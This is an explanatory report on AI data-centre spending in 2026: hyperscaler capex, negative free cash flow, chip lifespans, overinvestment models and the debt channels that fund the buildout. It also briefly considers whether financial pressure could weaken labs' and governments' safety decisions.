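# Financial and political fragility from concentrated bets on AI infrastructure

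## What is being built, what does it cost, and how could it become fragile?

An AI data centre is a large building, or a campus of them, full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on such sites. They have since raised those plans. They spent $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Other companies, lenders and governments have also bet on AI. If the bet fails, the losses could set off a financial crisis, and even if it succeeds, voters or politicians could turn against data-centre construction. The money at stake may also already be influencing how carefully companies develop AI and how strictly governments regulate it.

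### Inside a data centre, and who pays the rent

Most of the money is spent on equipment inside the building. Racks of servers hold very fast memory and processors, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Networking equipment connects thousands of servers so they can work on one job. Storage, cooling and a large electricity supply make up most of the rest. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute".

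The financial-data company FactSet (2026) estimates that processors and servers will take about 60%, or $380 billion, of the largest builders' data-centre spending in 2026, up from about 43% in 2022. Part of that increase comes from much higher prices for memory chips, which are scarce, so the dollar totals overstate how fast physical capacity is growing.

The mix of spending matters because chips go out of date sooner than buildings do. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its latest quarter's infrastructure spending went on servers and networking, with useful lives of around six years, and 35% on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years (reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald 2026). A company that wants to keep its capacity must therefore buy most of it again within a few years. FactSet's analysts point out that this makes spending plans harder to wind down.

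The main builders are the hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), which run very large data centres. The credit-rating agency Moody's (2026) found that they drive most data-centre construction, much of it through leases, where another company constructs the building and the hyperscaler promises to rent it. Hyperscalers use some of the capacity for their own products and rent out the rest as cloud computing. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave also rent out AI compute.

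The AI labs, the companies or divisions that develop the most capable models, are among the biggest tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from hyperscalers and others, while Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler. A single project can involve many parties. For example, on the grounds of a former uranium-enrichment plant in Ohio, SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is funding and building data centres meant to hold 8 gigawatts of AI computing, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. OpenAI will rent the data centres. Nvidia will supply the chips and has also guaranteed a lease worth on the order of $100 billion, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news service.

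Labs need compute to train AI models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by running enormous amounts of data through it, and larger models generally need more compute. Running the finished model, called inference, uses compute with every request. S&P Global (2026) reported that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply, and that the industry expects inference eventually to bring in more revenue than training. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to demand. FactSet's analysts cite agents and ever larger models as reasons the expected peak in spending growth keeps moving later. Models are also becoming more efficient, and Meta expects its Muse AI to be more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, but so far demand has grown faster than such savings.

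### The accounts of a small imaginary builder

Operating cash flow is the cash a company generates from running its business. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

A hypothetical company has $100 of operating cash flow and spends $60 of it on data centres. Apollo Academy (2025), the research site of the investment firm Apollo, gave the same 60% ratio for the five hyperscalers in 2025. The company's operating cash flow then grows by 23% a year and its capex by 70%, the rates that the research group Epoch AI measured for those five hyperscalers between spring 2023 and early 2026.

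| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash flow | $100 | $123 | $151 |
| Capex | $60 | $102 | $173 |
| Free cash flow | $40 | $21 | −$22 |
| Depreciation (six-year life) | $10 | $27 | $56 |
| Profit | $90 | $96 | $95 |

By the third year the company needs $22 from savings, lenders or the sale of new shares. Its profit has hardly changed, because depreciation charges an asset's cost against profit gradually over its useful life. (The table ignores tax, interest and older equipment.) If the equipment stayed useful for only three years, the third year's depreciation would be $112 and the profit $39. So a builder can report healthy profits and still run short of cash, and those profits depend on a guess about how long chips last.

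The company could also sign a 15-year lease on its next building and have a developer put it up. The developer would borrow the money, so the company's capex would fall, but the company would still owe the rent. Accountants do not count the promised rent as debt until the lease begins, so until then it is an off-balance-sheet obligation.

### How much, and who is counting

Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts yearly spending at $131 billion in 2021. Spending rose to $159 billion the next year, slipped to $154 billion in 2023, then jumped to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The chart also labels a figure of $777 billion for 2026 as "actual", but the year is not over, so that must be an estimate. In a separate analysis that also counts certain leases, Epoch AI estimated that spending grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to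 the end of 2025, a rate at which it doubles about every 15 months.

Spending has not slowed since. Fitzgerald calculated that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. Amazon alone spent almost $79 billion. The four companies now expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

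Forecasts for the coming years differ less than they appear to, because the forecasters count different companies. Moody's expects five US cloud companies and CoreWeave to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to 观点网's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gives a higher figure. The agency expects more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030, according to Reuters' Jones (2026) in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. A separate division, S&P Global Market Intelligence, instead adds up stock analysts' estimates. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) used that method to project $5.3 trillion of further spending by 2030. The December update raised the figure to $5.8 trillion, according to 智通财经's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍*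 (2026).

| Forecaster | Companies counted | Capex forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moody's | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave | About $800bn in 2026, over $1tn in 2027 |
| S&P Global Ratings | The same five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Over $1.3tn in 2027, over $7tn for 2025–2030 |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence | The five hyperscalers only | $5.8tn for 2026–2030 |

SpaceX, which also owns large AI data centres, probably accounts for some of the gap between the two rating agencies' figures for 2027. Vanguard's series seems to cover the same five companies as Market Intelligence's, because its figures for 2021–2025 add up to $1.1 trillion, the same as Market Intelligence's total for the past five years.

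Vanguard's chart shows spending reaching $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying roughly flat, at $1.2 trillion in 2030. S&P Global Ratings' analysts similarly assume that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028. The market researcher Dell'Oro expects worldwide data-centre capex to reach $1.7 trillion by 2030, according to Business Journal Daily. That figure includes smaller cloud companies and governments' own projects.

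The plateau is somewhat doubtful because recent forecasts have been far too low. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in January 2026 Moody's expected its six companies to invest $500 billion that year. Its forecast for 2027 was $600 billion, according to Connect CRE's *Moody’s: Global Data Center Spending to Reach $3T Over Next Five Years*. Eleven months later, Moody's had raised both forecasts by at least 60%. Stock analysts' consensus for 2026 also rose, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Spending could still plateau, for example if the money runs out.

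### The point where spending passed income

Epoch AI calculated that if the five hyperscalers' combined capex kept growing at 70% a year and their operating cash flow at 23%, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting point moved that date by about a quarter in either direction. Epoch AI stresses that this is a simple extension of past trends.

It turned out to be about right. In that quarter, free cash flow was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Epoch AI's trend lines had Alphabet turning negative early in 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, so both did so earlier than projected. The reason, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), is that the four companies' cash capex rose by 108% from a year earlier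 while their operating cash flow rose by only 10.4%.

One quarter is limited evidence, and this one was unusual. Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and built up stocks of its own AI chips for sale, though without the fine it would still have been almost $4 billion short. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together had positive free cash flow of $62 billion by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209 billion a year before. Amazon's capex also exceeded its operating cash flow in 2021 and 2022, according to Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow looks stronger than it should because the company relies more than the others on finance leases, which work much like buying on instalments and involve little cash at signing.

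Moody's compares its six companies' $800 billion of capex for 2026 with the $644 billion of cash flow they generated, after dividends, in the twelve months to June. The $156 billion difference is a fair rough measure of how much the companies would have to raise or take from savings if they kept paying dividends. It is not a free cash flow figure, because the periods do not match and free cash flow does not normally subtract dividends.

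S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at all six companies it examines in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. The stock analysts whose estimates Market Intelligence collects now expect capex to exceed operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. Companies are already filling the gap with outside money. According to FactSet, new borrowing by the five hyperscalers rose from 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

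None of this means the hyperscalers are in trouble. All five are profitable, and revenue at Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses grew by 39%, 48% and 103% in the third quarter, according to 王. A builder pays for a data centre at the start and earns from it for years, so even a successful expansion would have negative cash flow in its early stages. Investors have nevertheless become more wary. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, the day after it reported that its quarterly cloud revenue had doubled. Meta's shares fell after earnings that Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, said looked strong at first glance.

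### A few companies, and a large share of growth

The five hyperscalers accounted for 13% of all capital spending by companies in the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, in 2020. Their share reached 30% in 2025, and estimates collected by S&P Global Market Intelligence put it at 52% by 2028, when five boards of directors would control more than half of the index's capital spending. Leading Chinese technology companies are expected to spend far less. Moody's forecasts about $140 billion for them in 2026, less than a fifth of its total for the six US companies, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

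The customers may be even more concentrated than the builders. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future revenue. Two loss-making labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for 40% of it, or about $998 billion, according to a Market Intelligence update that 智通财经 reported. Much of this order book, which would normally reassure lenders, therefore depends on whether the two labs can keep raising or earning money.

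Fortune (2026) cited the economist Torsten Slok's estimate of $646 billion in data-centre capex, about 2% of US GDP. The spending accounts for a much larger share of GDP growth, because growth depends on how fast spending rises. At the start of 2026, the four companies planned to spend about $290 billion more than in 2025, an increase equal to roughly 0.9% of GDP. That is an upper limit on their contribution to growth, since some of the money goes abroad or on imported equipment, and some of the increase reflects higher prices. S&P estimates that about half of US private-sector growth over the past year came from high-tech and AI-related activity, 冀 reported. That category is broader than data centres, so half is too high for construction and chips alone. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes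 the contribution more loosely as "a substantial share of economic growth".

If spending levels off after 2027, as Vanguard's chart projects, its direct contribution to growth would drop to about zero, even though companies would still be spending over $1 trillion a year. The economy would lose that source of growth even without a crash.

### Financial and political fragility

A bet on AI is financially fragile if its losses would spread, with one company's failure leaving another unable to pay, until they reach people who never chose to bet on AI. At the extreme, this becomes systemic risk, where losses in one part of the financial system stop the rest from working normally. A large bet doesn't always create this danger. If Microsoft spent its own cash on data centres that nobody turned out to need, its shareholders would be poorer, but the losses would not have to spread much further.

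The Ohio site shows how losses could spread. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, SB Energy would lose the income meant to pay for the buildings. Nvidia would then have to make good on its guarantee, probably while demand for its chips was also falling. Such a promise to cover another company's losses, called a backstop, limits the damage from the first failure only as long as the guarantor is financially sound. Tobias Adrian, an adviser at the International Monetary Fund, has warned that AI companies' investments in one another could quickly spread one company's trouble to the rest.

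How far this has gone is still debatable. The BIS bulletin judged the risks to financial stability moderate in January 2026. Later that year, Market Intelligence's analysts wrote that the buildout had "not yet developed the financing characteristics that made the dot-com build-out fragile", because companies were mostly paying from their own cash. The third-quarter results have since weakened that argument, though hyperscalers can still borrow far more easily than the smaller companies around them.

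Political fragility can take two forms. First, data centres need permits, grid connections and often tax breaks, and officials can withdraw any of these if residents blame the buildings for high electricity bills or if the public turns against AI. That could stop projects that make financial sense. Second, a government whose economic growth depends on AI spending may lose the independence it needs to oversee the builders. It may not dare to withdraw its support, or to impose rules that might slow the spending, even when it has good reason to.

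### The chain to test

The suspicion that money influences safety rests on three claims: financial commitments to AI infrastructure create fragility, this fragility puts pressure on executives and officials, and the pressure changes their safety decisions. Safety decisions here are choices by a company or a government about testing, delaying, restricting or overseeing an AI system.

The first link holds only where builders rely on borrowed money, guarantees, or tenants who might not pay, no matter how much they build.

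An imaginary lab that owes $12 billion a year in rent for compute illustrates the second. If it holds back a new model for three months of extra testing, it still pays $3 billion in rent during the delay. Its older models keep earning, so the delay costs it the additional revenue the new model would have brought in. A lab with plenty of cash can absorb that loss, but it could threaten the survival of a lab that has to show rising revenue before its next fundraising round. Governments face a similar problem when a rule that delays AI systems also delays investment. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion of capex in 2027 is likely "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", which appears to mean a deliberate slowdown. If so, a decision to be more careful could disrupt the spending plans.

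The third link is the hardest to establish. Labs also hurry because their rivals do, and would even without debt, so evidence that a company cut its testing short is not enough. It would help to know whether companies became less careful as their finances tightened, or whether those with heavy obligations behaved differently from richer companies under the same competitive pressure. Debt could even make labs more careful, because an accident might drive away a lab's customers or bring in harsh regulation, and a lender who expects repayment over 15 years has reason to worry about both.

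## Could companies be building more than AI will earn back?

Heavy borrowing leads to losses only if data centres earn less than their owners have promised to pay. How much the data centres need to earn depends largely on how long their chips last, which is still uncertain.

### What a trillion dollars has to earn

Suppose companies invest $1 trillion, 60% of it in chips that last five years and 40% in buildings that last twenty. The chips lose $120 billion of value a year and the buildings $20 billion, so depreciation is $140 billion. Investors also want a return, say 8%, which adds $80 billion. The data centres therefore have to earn $220 billion a year after paying for power and staff. If the chips last only three years, that rises to $300 billion.

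| Chip life | Yearly depreciation | With 8% return | As equal yearly payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $220bn | $300bn | $274bn |
| 5 years | $140bn | $220bn | $191bn |
| 6 years | $120bn | $200bn | $171bn |

The last column treats the investment like a mortgage at 8%. Its figures are lower because the simple sum applies 8% to the whole trillion every year, even after the owners have recovered part of it. Revenue has to be higher than any of these figures because it must also cover power, staff and repairs. If those took 30 cents of every dollar (an invented share), the five-year case would need about $314 billion of sales.

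By Vanguard's figures, the five hyperscalers' capex for 2024–2026 totals about $1.43 trillion. At $220 billion a year per trillion spent, that investment would have to earn about $315 billion a year. Part of the money went on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so AI has to earn less than that. But the required earnings would grow if companies kept spending. At $1.1 trillion a year, roughly the plateau Vanguard's chart projects, depreciation alone would be about $770 billion a year after five years.

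### Counting customers' money once

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). More recent figures are higher. They are run-rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Together they total $131 billion, or 60% of what the imaginary trillion needs, without subtracting what the labs pay their own researchers.

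Adding the revenue of the cloud divisions would count many dollars twice. For example, a customer might pay $100 to use Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic might then pay Amazon $60 for the servers. If both companies record the sale in full, their combined revenue is $260, although the customer paid only $100. The overlap could be very large. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

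Rent from a loss-making lab is also weak evidence of demand, because investors are paying part of it. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter even as its revenue grew.

However, the $131 billion leaves out a lot of real income. Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, Meta uses AI to sell more advertising, and many businesses rent chips to run models that neither lab made. So customers probably spend well over $131 billion on AI in total. It is hard to say how much more, because the hyperscalers' AI income is mixed with income from their older businesses.

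Growth could close the gap quickly. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, its revenue would reach about $79 billion a quarter within a year, an annual pace of $318 billion. But its growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and it has probably slowed again since. Its run-rate at the end of October was $81 billion, while growth of 47% a quarter would have brought it closer to $90 billion, though this depends on how the company calculates it. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

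Anthropic's spending commitments show how much growth the labs are counting on. The company has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This averages almost $110 billion a year, more than its current annualized revenue. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is in no immediate danger, but it needs much higher revenue well before 2030.

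### How long chips stay useful

Alphabet assumes in its accounts that servers and networking equipment have a useful life of about six years. A chip may well run longer, but its owner should switch it off once the rent it earns no longer covers the cost of power and space.

Suppose a chip rents for $100 a month in its first year and costs $25 a month to run. If rents fall by 30% a year, the chip earns only $24 a month in its fifth year, so it is worth running for only four years. If rents fall by 20% a year, it is worth running for seven. At the 30% rate, the owner makes almost 80% of the chip's lifetime surplus in the first two years, so a chip that sits in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection can lose much of its value before it is switched on.

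Current rental prices suggest that compute is scarce. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term deals in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In its filing, Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, and gives this as the main reason a $974 million operating profit turned into a loss. (A further $2 billion came from non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.) If labs will pay a premium for whatever is available, owners can probably keep older chips rented out. High memory prices should help too, because they make replacement chips more expensive.

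The same prices are also a reason for caution, because an owner who accepts a lower rent in exchange for a long contract may expect rents to fall, or may simply value the certainty. One lab's costs over one quarter can't show which explanation is right, or what a five-year-old chip will earn once much more capacity has opened.

If companies have overestimated how long their chips will last, correcting the mistake would reduce profits suddenly. When a company shortens an asset's expected life, it generally has to spread the remaining book value over the years left, without restating earlier accounts. The $600 billion of chips in the example would have $360 billion of value left on the books after two years on a five-year schedule. If the owners then decided that the chips would last only three years in total, they would have to charge all $360 billion in the third year, instead of the planned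 $120 billion. The charge would not use any cash, but a lender who relied on the chips as collateral would have much less security.

### Why sensible firms may build too much

Economists have worked backwards from AI firms' spending plans to the beliefs that would justify them. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, one such calculation implies a 170% jump in productivity, assuming the firms judge their own prospects accurately. Windfall Trust points out that firms may also overinvest because they are racing for a winner-takes-all prize, which would make heavy spending weaker evidence of how much AI will earn.

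A simple contest shows how this can happen even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose five identical firms compete for a prize worth $5 trillion, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If the prize is V, a firm spends x, and all firms together spend X, the firm's expected profit is V·x/X − x. It spends more until an extra dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n identical firms, X = nx, so total spending is V(n − 1)/n. For five firms and a $5 trillion prize, that is $4 trillion, or $800 billion each.

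Each firm spends $800 billion and expects to win $1 trillion, for an expected gain of $200 billion. If all five agreed to halve their spending, each would still have one chance in five of winning, and its expected gain would rise to $600 billion. But a firm that broke the agreement and went back to spending $800 billion would have one chance in three and an expected gain of $867 billion. A firm that cut its spending to $400 billion while its rivals stayed at $800 billion would expect to gain only $156 billion.

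So all five keep spending, and four of them lose $800 billion each. If they borrowed the money, their lenders may lose too.

This toy model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the prize is fixed and that spending only changes each firm's odds of winning it. Real data centres do useful work, and a firm that comes second can still sell its services. An estimate of how much spending is excessive has to account for the value that investment creates.

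### The BIS model of the race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI investment as a contest that runs over time. Firms compete for a few dominant positions, and committing money early gives them a head start. They pay for some of the investment with debt and with stakes in one another. If revenue then disappoints, indebted firms may have to sell specialised hardware quickly, which pushes down its price.

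In a 1992 article on such fire sales, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that the natural buyers of a specialised asset are other firms in the same industry, which tend to be short of money when the seller is. A hall full of AI chips has few uses outside the AI industry, unlike an office block, which can be let to tenants in other industries.

The researchers based the model's numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals. Under conservative assumptions, the modeled firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, meaning the amount that would be best for society as a whole. The figure rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, because lower prices then bring in fewer new customers and the extra capacity mostly takes customers from rivals. If the $800 billion that Moody's expects six companies to spend in 2026 were 1.5 times the efficient amount, about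 $270 billion of it would be excess. At three times, the excess would be over $530 billion.

In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the losses from fire sales grow with debt. The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely, because firms spend the money before they know how productive the technology will be. The boom can last only if productivity turns out to be strong.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* used a model of this kind to compare a scenario in which AI brings in all the revenue that firms expect with one in which its productivity is half as high and investors withdraw some of their financing. The industry's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) shrinks as firms commit more money, and in the second scenario it can turn negative. The scenarios cover up to about $4.5 trillion of AI capex between 2025 and 2030. S&P Global Market Intelligence's latest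 projection of $5.8 trillion for 2026–2030 is well above that, though it includes spending unrelated to AI.

The working paper also uses a network analysis to trace how stress in one firm could reach others through their financial exposures. For instance, a failing lab would leave a cloud company with unpaid rent and worthless shares, and that company might then cancel chip orders. The researchers found that a single failure can spread, especially where the network is more concentrated. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a similar loop in which disappointing demand makes investors less willing to fund the buildout, so firms cut capacity just as competition gets harder. Its survey of the main deals also shows that the links between firms are uncertain, because widely quoted totals mix signed contracts with letters of intent.

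The 1.5 figure comes from a model, not from a count of idle data centres, and none of this is a forecast of a crash. The result depends mostly on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market, which so far looks uncertain. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and lower prices on new models, which suggests strong competition. If that continues, firms may be spending to win a dominant position that none of them will get. Customers would benefit from the low prices, but the builders would find it even harder to recover their money.

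In its April 2026 assessment of global financial stability, the IMF was also less worried about the near term. It warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and hurt firms that rely on circular financing, but judged the effect on financial stability to be modest at that point.

### The case for building this much

AI companies are currently short of computing capacity. Anthropic, which has $146.6 billion at its disposal, paid extra for compute because it could not get enough on better terms, and Microsoft spent less than planned because its suppliers were late. These shortages are evidence against the view that there is already a glut, which would normally lead to empty space and falling rents.

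Shortages can themselves cause overbuilding. BIS economists warn that firms facing temporary bottlenecks in chips, electricity and grid equipment may sign long contracts to secure future capacity, then be stuck with them if demand is lower than expected. Anthropic's commitments may be an example, since it plans to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. That is reasonable for one lab, but if every lab does the same, much of the new capacity could arrive at once.

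Still, this reply holds only if demand falls short, and so far AI revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year, which few businesses of any size have managed. Better models could sustain this growth by making existing hardware more valuable. A chip that could only run a chatbot two years ago can now run an agent that does a long piece of paid work, so better software may extend a chip's useful life, even though newer hardware shortens it. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper but people use it twenty times as much, the industry needs twice the compute.

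The potential market is also huge. Studies of individual tasks often find that AI saves 20–50% of workers' time, according to the BIS annual report. Estimated productivity gains for whole economies are lower, at less than 1% a year, because businesses need time to reorganise their work. But even half a percentage point of extra growth a year would add about $800 billion to the US economy's annual output after five years, from a base of roughly $32 trillion. If AI companies could charge for a quarter of that, they would earn $200 billion a year from the US alone. This would nearly pay for the hypothetical $1 trillion of spending, but not for $5 trillion or $6 trillion. *AI and the global economy*, a July 2026 BIS bulletin, describes the productivity gains as potentially large but uncertain and uneven.

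The BIS annual report models two outcomes that are more extreme. In the first, AI systems learn to improve themselves and produce new ideas, and growth could accelerate far beyond any historical rate. Today's spending would then look small. In the second, automation takes so much income from workers that too few customers are left to buy what AI produces.

In the five-year example, AI companies capture only a quarter of the benefit, and everyone else gets $600 billion a year. So builders could lose money on data centres that were well worth building for society. Any public benefit that the BIS model leaves out would also raise the efficient level of investment. In the conservative case, that level would have to be 50% higher for current spending to be right. An increase of that size seems possible if AI speeds up medical research, for example, but the increase needed in the case where firms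 invest three times too much seems less likely. Lenders could still lose money either way, because borrowers can't repay loans with benefits that went to other people.

Whether AI is a bubble is a slightly different question, because a bubble concerns prices. An asset is in a bubble when its price is higher than its likely future earnings can justify, often because buyers hope to resell it for more. Companies can overbuild data centres while shares are fairly priced, or the other way round. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that the answer varies across the industry. They see signs of a bubble in highly valued private labs, speculative data-centre projects and AI apps with thin profits, but consider the valuations of the largest listed infrastructure companies better supported, citing Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from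 data centres.

Their distinction is useful, but Nvidia's sales are weak evidence for it. Most of that revenue comes from the builders' capex, so it would be just as strong if the builders were making a mistake. Shareholders and lenders also seem to disagree about the boom. *Financing the AI boom* noted in January that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. Part of this gap is natural, because shareholders gain if AI does spectacularly well, while lenders at best get their money back with interest.

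### What would show who is right

Rents for old chips would be the best evidence of how long chips stay useful. If chips in their fifth year still earned clearly more than their running costs after several large new sites had opened, a life of five or six years would look realistic, and the builders would need closer to $200 billion than $300 billion a year for each trillion dollars spent. If owners were switching off three-year-old chips that still worked, the higher figure would apply, and many companies' reported profits would have been too high.

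The premium for short-term compute should shrink as new capacity opens, and that alone wouldn't be a bad sign. It would be more worrying if short-term rents fell below long-term contract prices, because tenants with those contracts would be paying more than the market rate and would have a reason to renegotiate or default.

The revenue that matters is what final customers pay, counted once. For the builders to be right, it has to grow by about $200–300 billion a year for every trillion dollars they add, and by more once running costs are included. Steady prices would support their case, as would labs paying their rent from sales rather than new fundraising. A few more quarters like OpenAI's October and November would count against them, especially if labs were cutting prices at the time, since that would suggest that cheaper AI no longer brings in many new customers. The BIS model's higher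 estimate, of three times the efficient level, would then look more plausible than its lower one.

Growing order books and rising capex would not settle much, because both would also rise in a race that was going to end badly.

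## Who lends the money, and who loses if a tenant cannot pay?

When a data centre earns less than its owners need, the owners lose their stake first. Junior lenders, who accepted more risk in return for more interest, lose money next. Senior lenders lose last because they have first claim on whatever is left. A hyperscaler or chip maker may also have promised to cover part of the loss.

Borrowing has risen very fast. By October 2026 the US Federal Reserve had counted over $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing, against $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Advanced computing accounts for about 31% of this year's investment-grade debt issuance by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe.)

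### The main ways to borrow

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, estimated the size of several channels in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

| Channel | Who borrows | What backs the loan | Who loses first | Hepp's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate bonds | A hyperscaler | The whole company's income | Its shareholders | $520bn |
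| Loans backed by long leases | A developer | The building and the tenant's rent | The developer | $250bn |
| SPV debt | A company set up for one project | The project's assets and rent | The SPV's owners, then junior lenders | No separate figure |
| Loans secured on chips | A specialist such as CoreWeave | The chips and customer contracts | The specialist's shareholders | $35bn |
| Private credit | Any of the borrowers above | Varies | The borrower's owners, then the fund's investors | $200bn |
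| Supplier guarantees | A supplier's customer, or its SPV | The supplier's promise, on top of other security | The borrower's owners, then often the supplier | Too opaque to measure |

Another $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities brings the sum of the estimates to about $1.07 trillion. The Fed's estimate of outstanding debt is similar, at over $1.1 trillion, but the two don't really agree because the Fed counted only public debt, while Hepp included private loans.

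Corporate bonds are the simplest channel. Someone who lends to Amazon has a claim on the whole company, so one empty data centre has little effect on whether they are repaid. The five hyperscalers sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Most of the 2025 bonds run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), so the companies won't have to refinance most of them soon. The cost of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default has risen, especially for the lower-rated companies. Oracle's debt was one notch above junk by August, according to The Business Times' *US$70 billion in ‘phantom liabilities’* (2026).

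A developer without much money of its own can borrow because a hyperscaler has signed a lease. Its lenders rely mostly on the tenant, so the lease terms matter a lot. Hepp points out that a 10-year contract offers little protection if the tenant can cancel it after 90 days. Developers' loans also fall due sooner than hyperscalers' bonds. A developer that has never missed a payment could still fail if it needs a new loan when lenders have lost faith in its tenant.

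Investment firms and a hyperscaler can also set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), usually with the hyperscaler as a minority owner. The SPV borrows, builds the data centre and repays its lenders from the hyperscaler's rent. The hyperscaler may add guarantees. BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing", because the hyperscaler has an obligation very like debt while most of the actual debt is in the SPV's accounts.

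If a borrower stops paying a loan secured on chips, the lender can take the chips and sell them, much as a car lender would sell a car. Nobody yet knows what used AI chips would fetch, especially in a fire sale. It may also be unclear who has a claim on which assets. In its annual report in June, the BIS flagged poorly disclosed pledging of assets as a risk (Constantin, 2026, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard*). A lender that doesn't know what a borrower has already pledged elsewhere can easily overestimate how well its own loan is secured.

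Private credit is a type of lender more than a type of loan. Private funds buy SPV debt, finance developers and lend against chips. This makes Hepp's $200 billion figure for private credit hard to separate cleanly from his other figures, and he describes it as an estimate, not an observed total. When these funds lose money, so do the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (US funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) also hold some of the riskier debt.

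### An SPV with $5 billion still to repay

A residual-value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is later worth less than an agreed sum. The Business Times describes how one works in a typical chip deal. If the tenant stops paying, the SPV first tries to lease the chips to someone else or sell them. The guarantor pays only if that doesn't raise enough.

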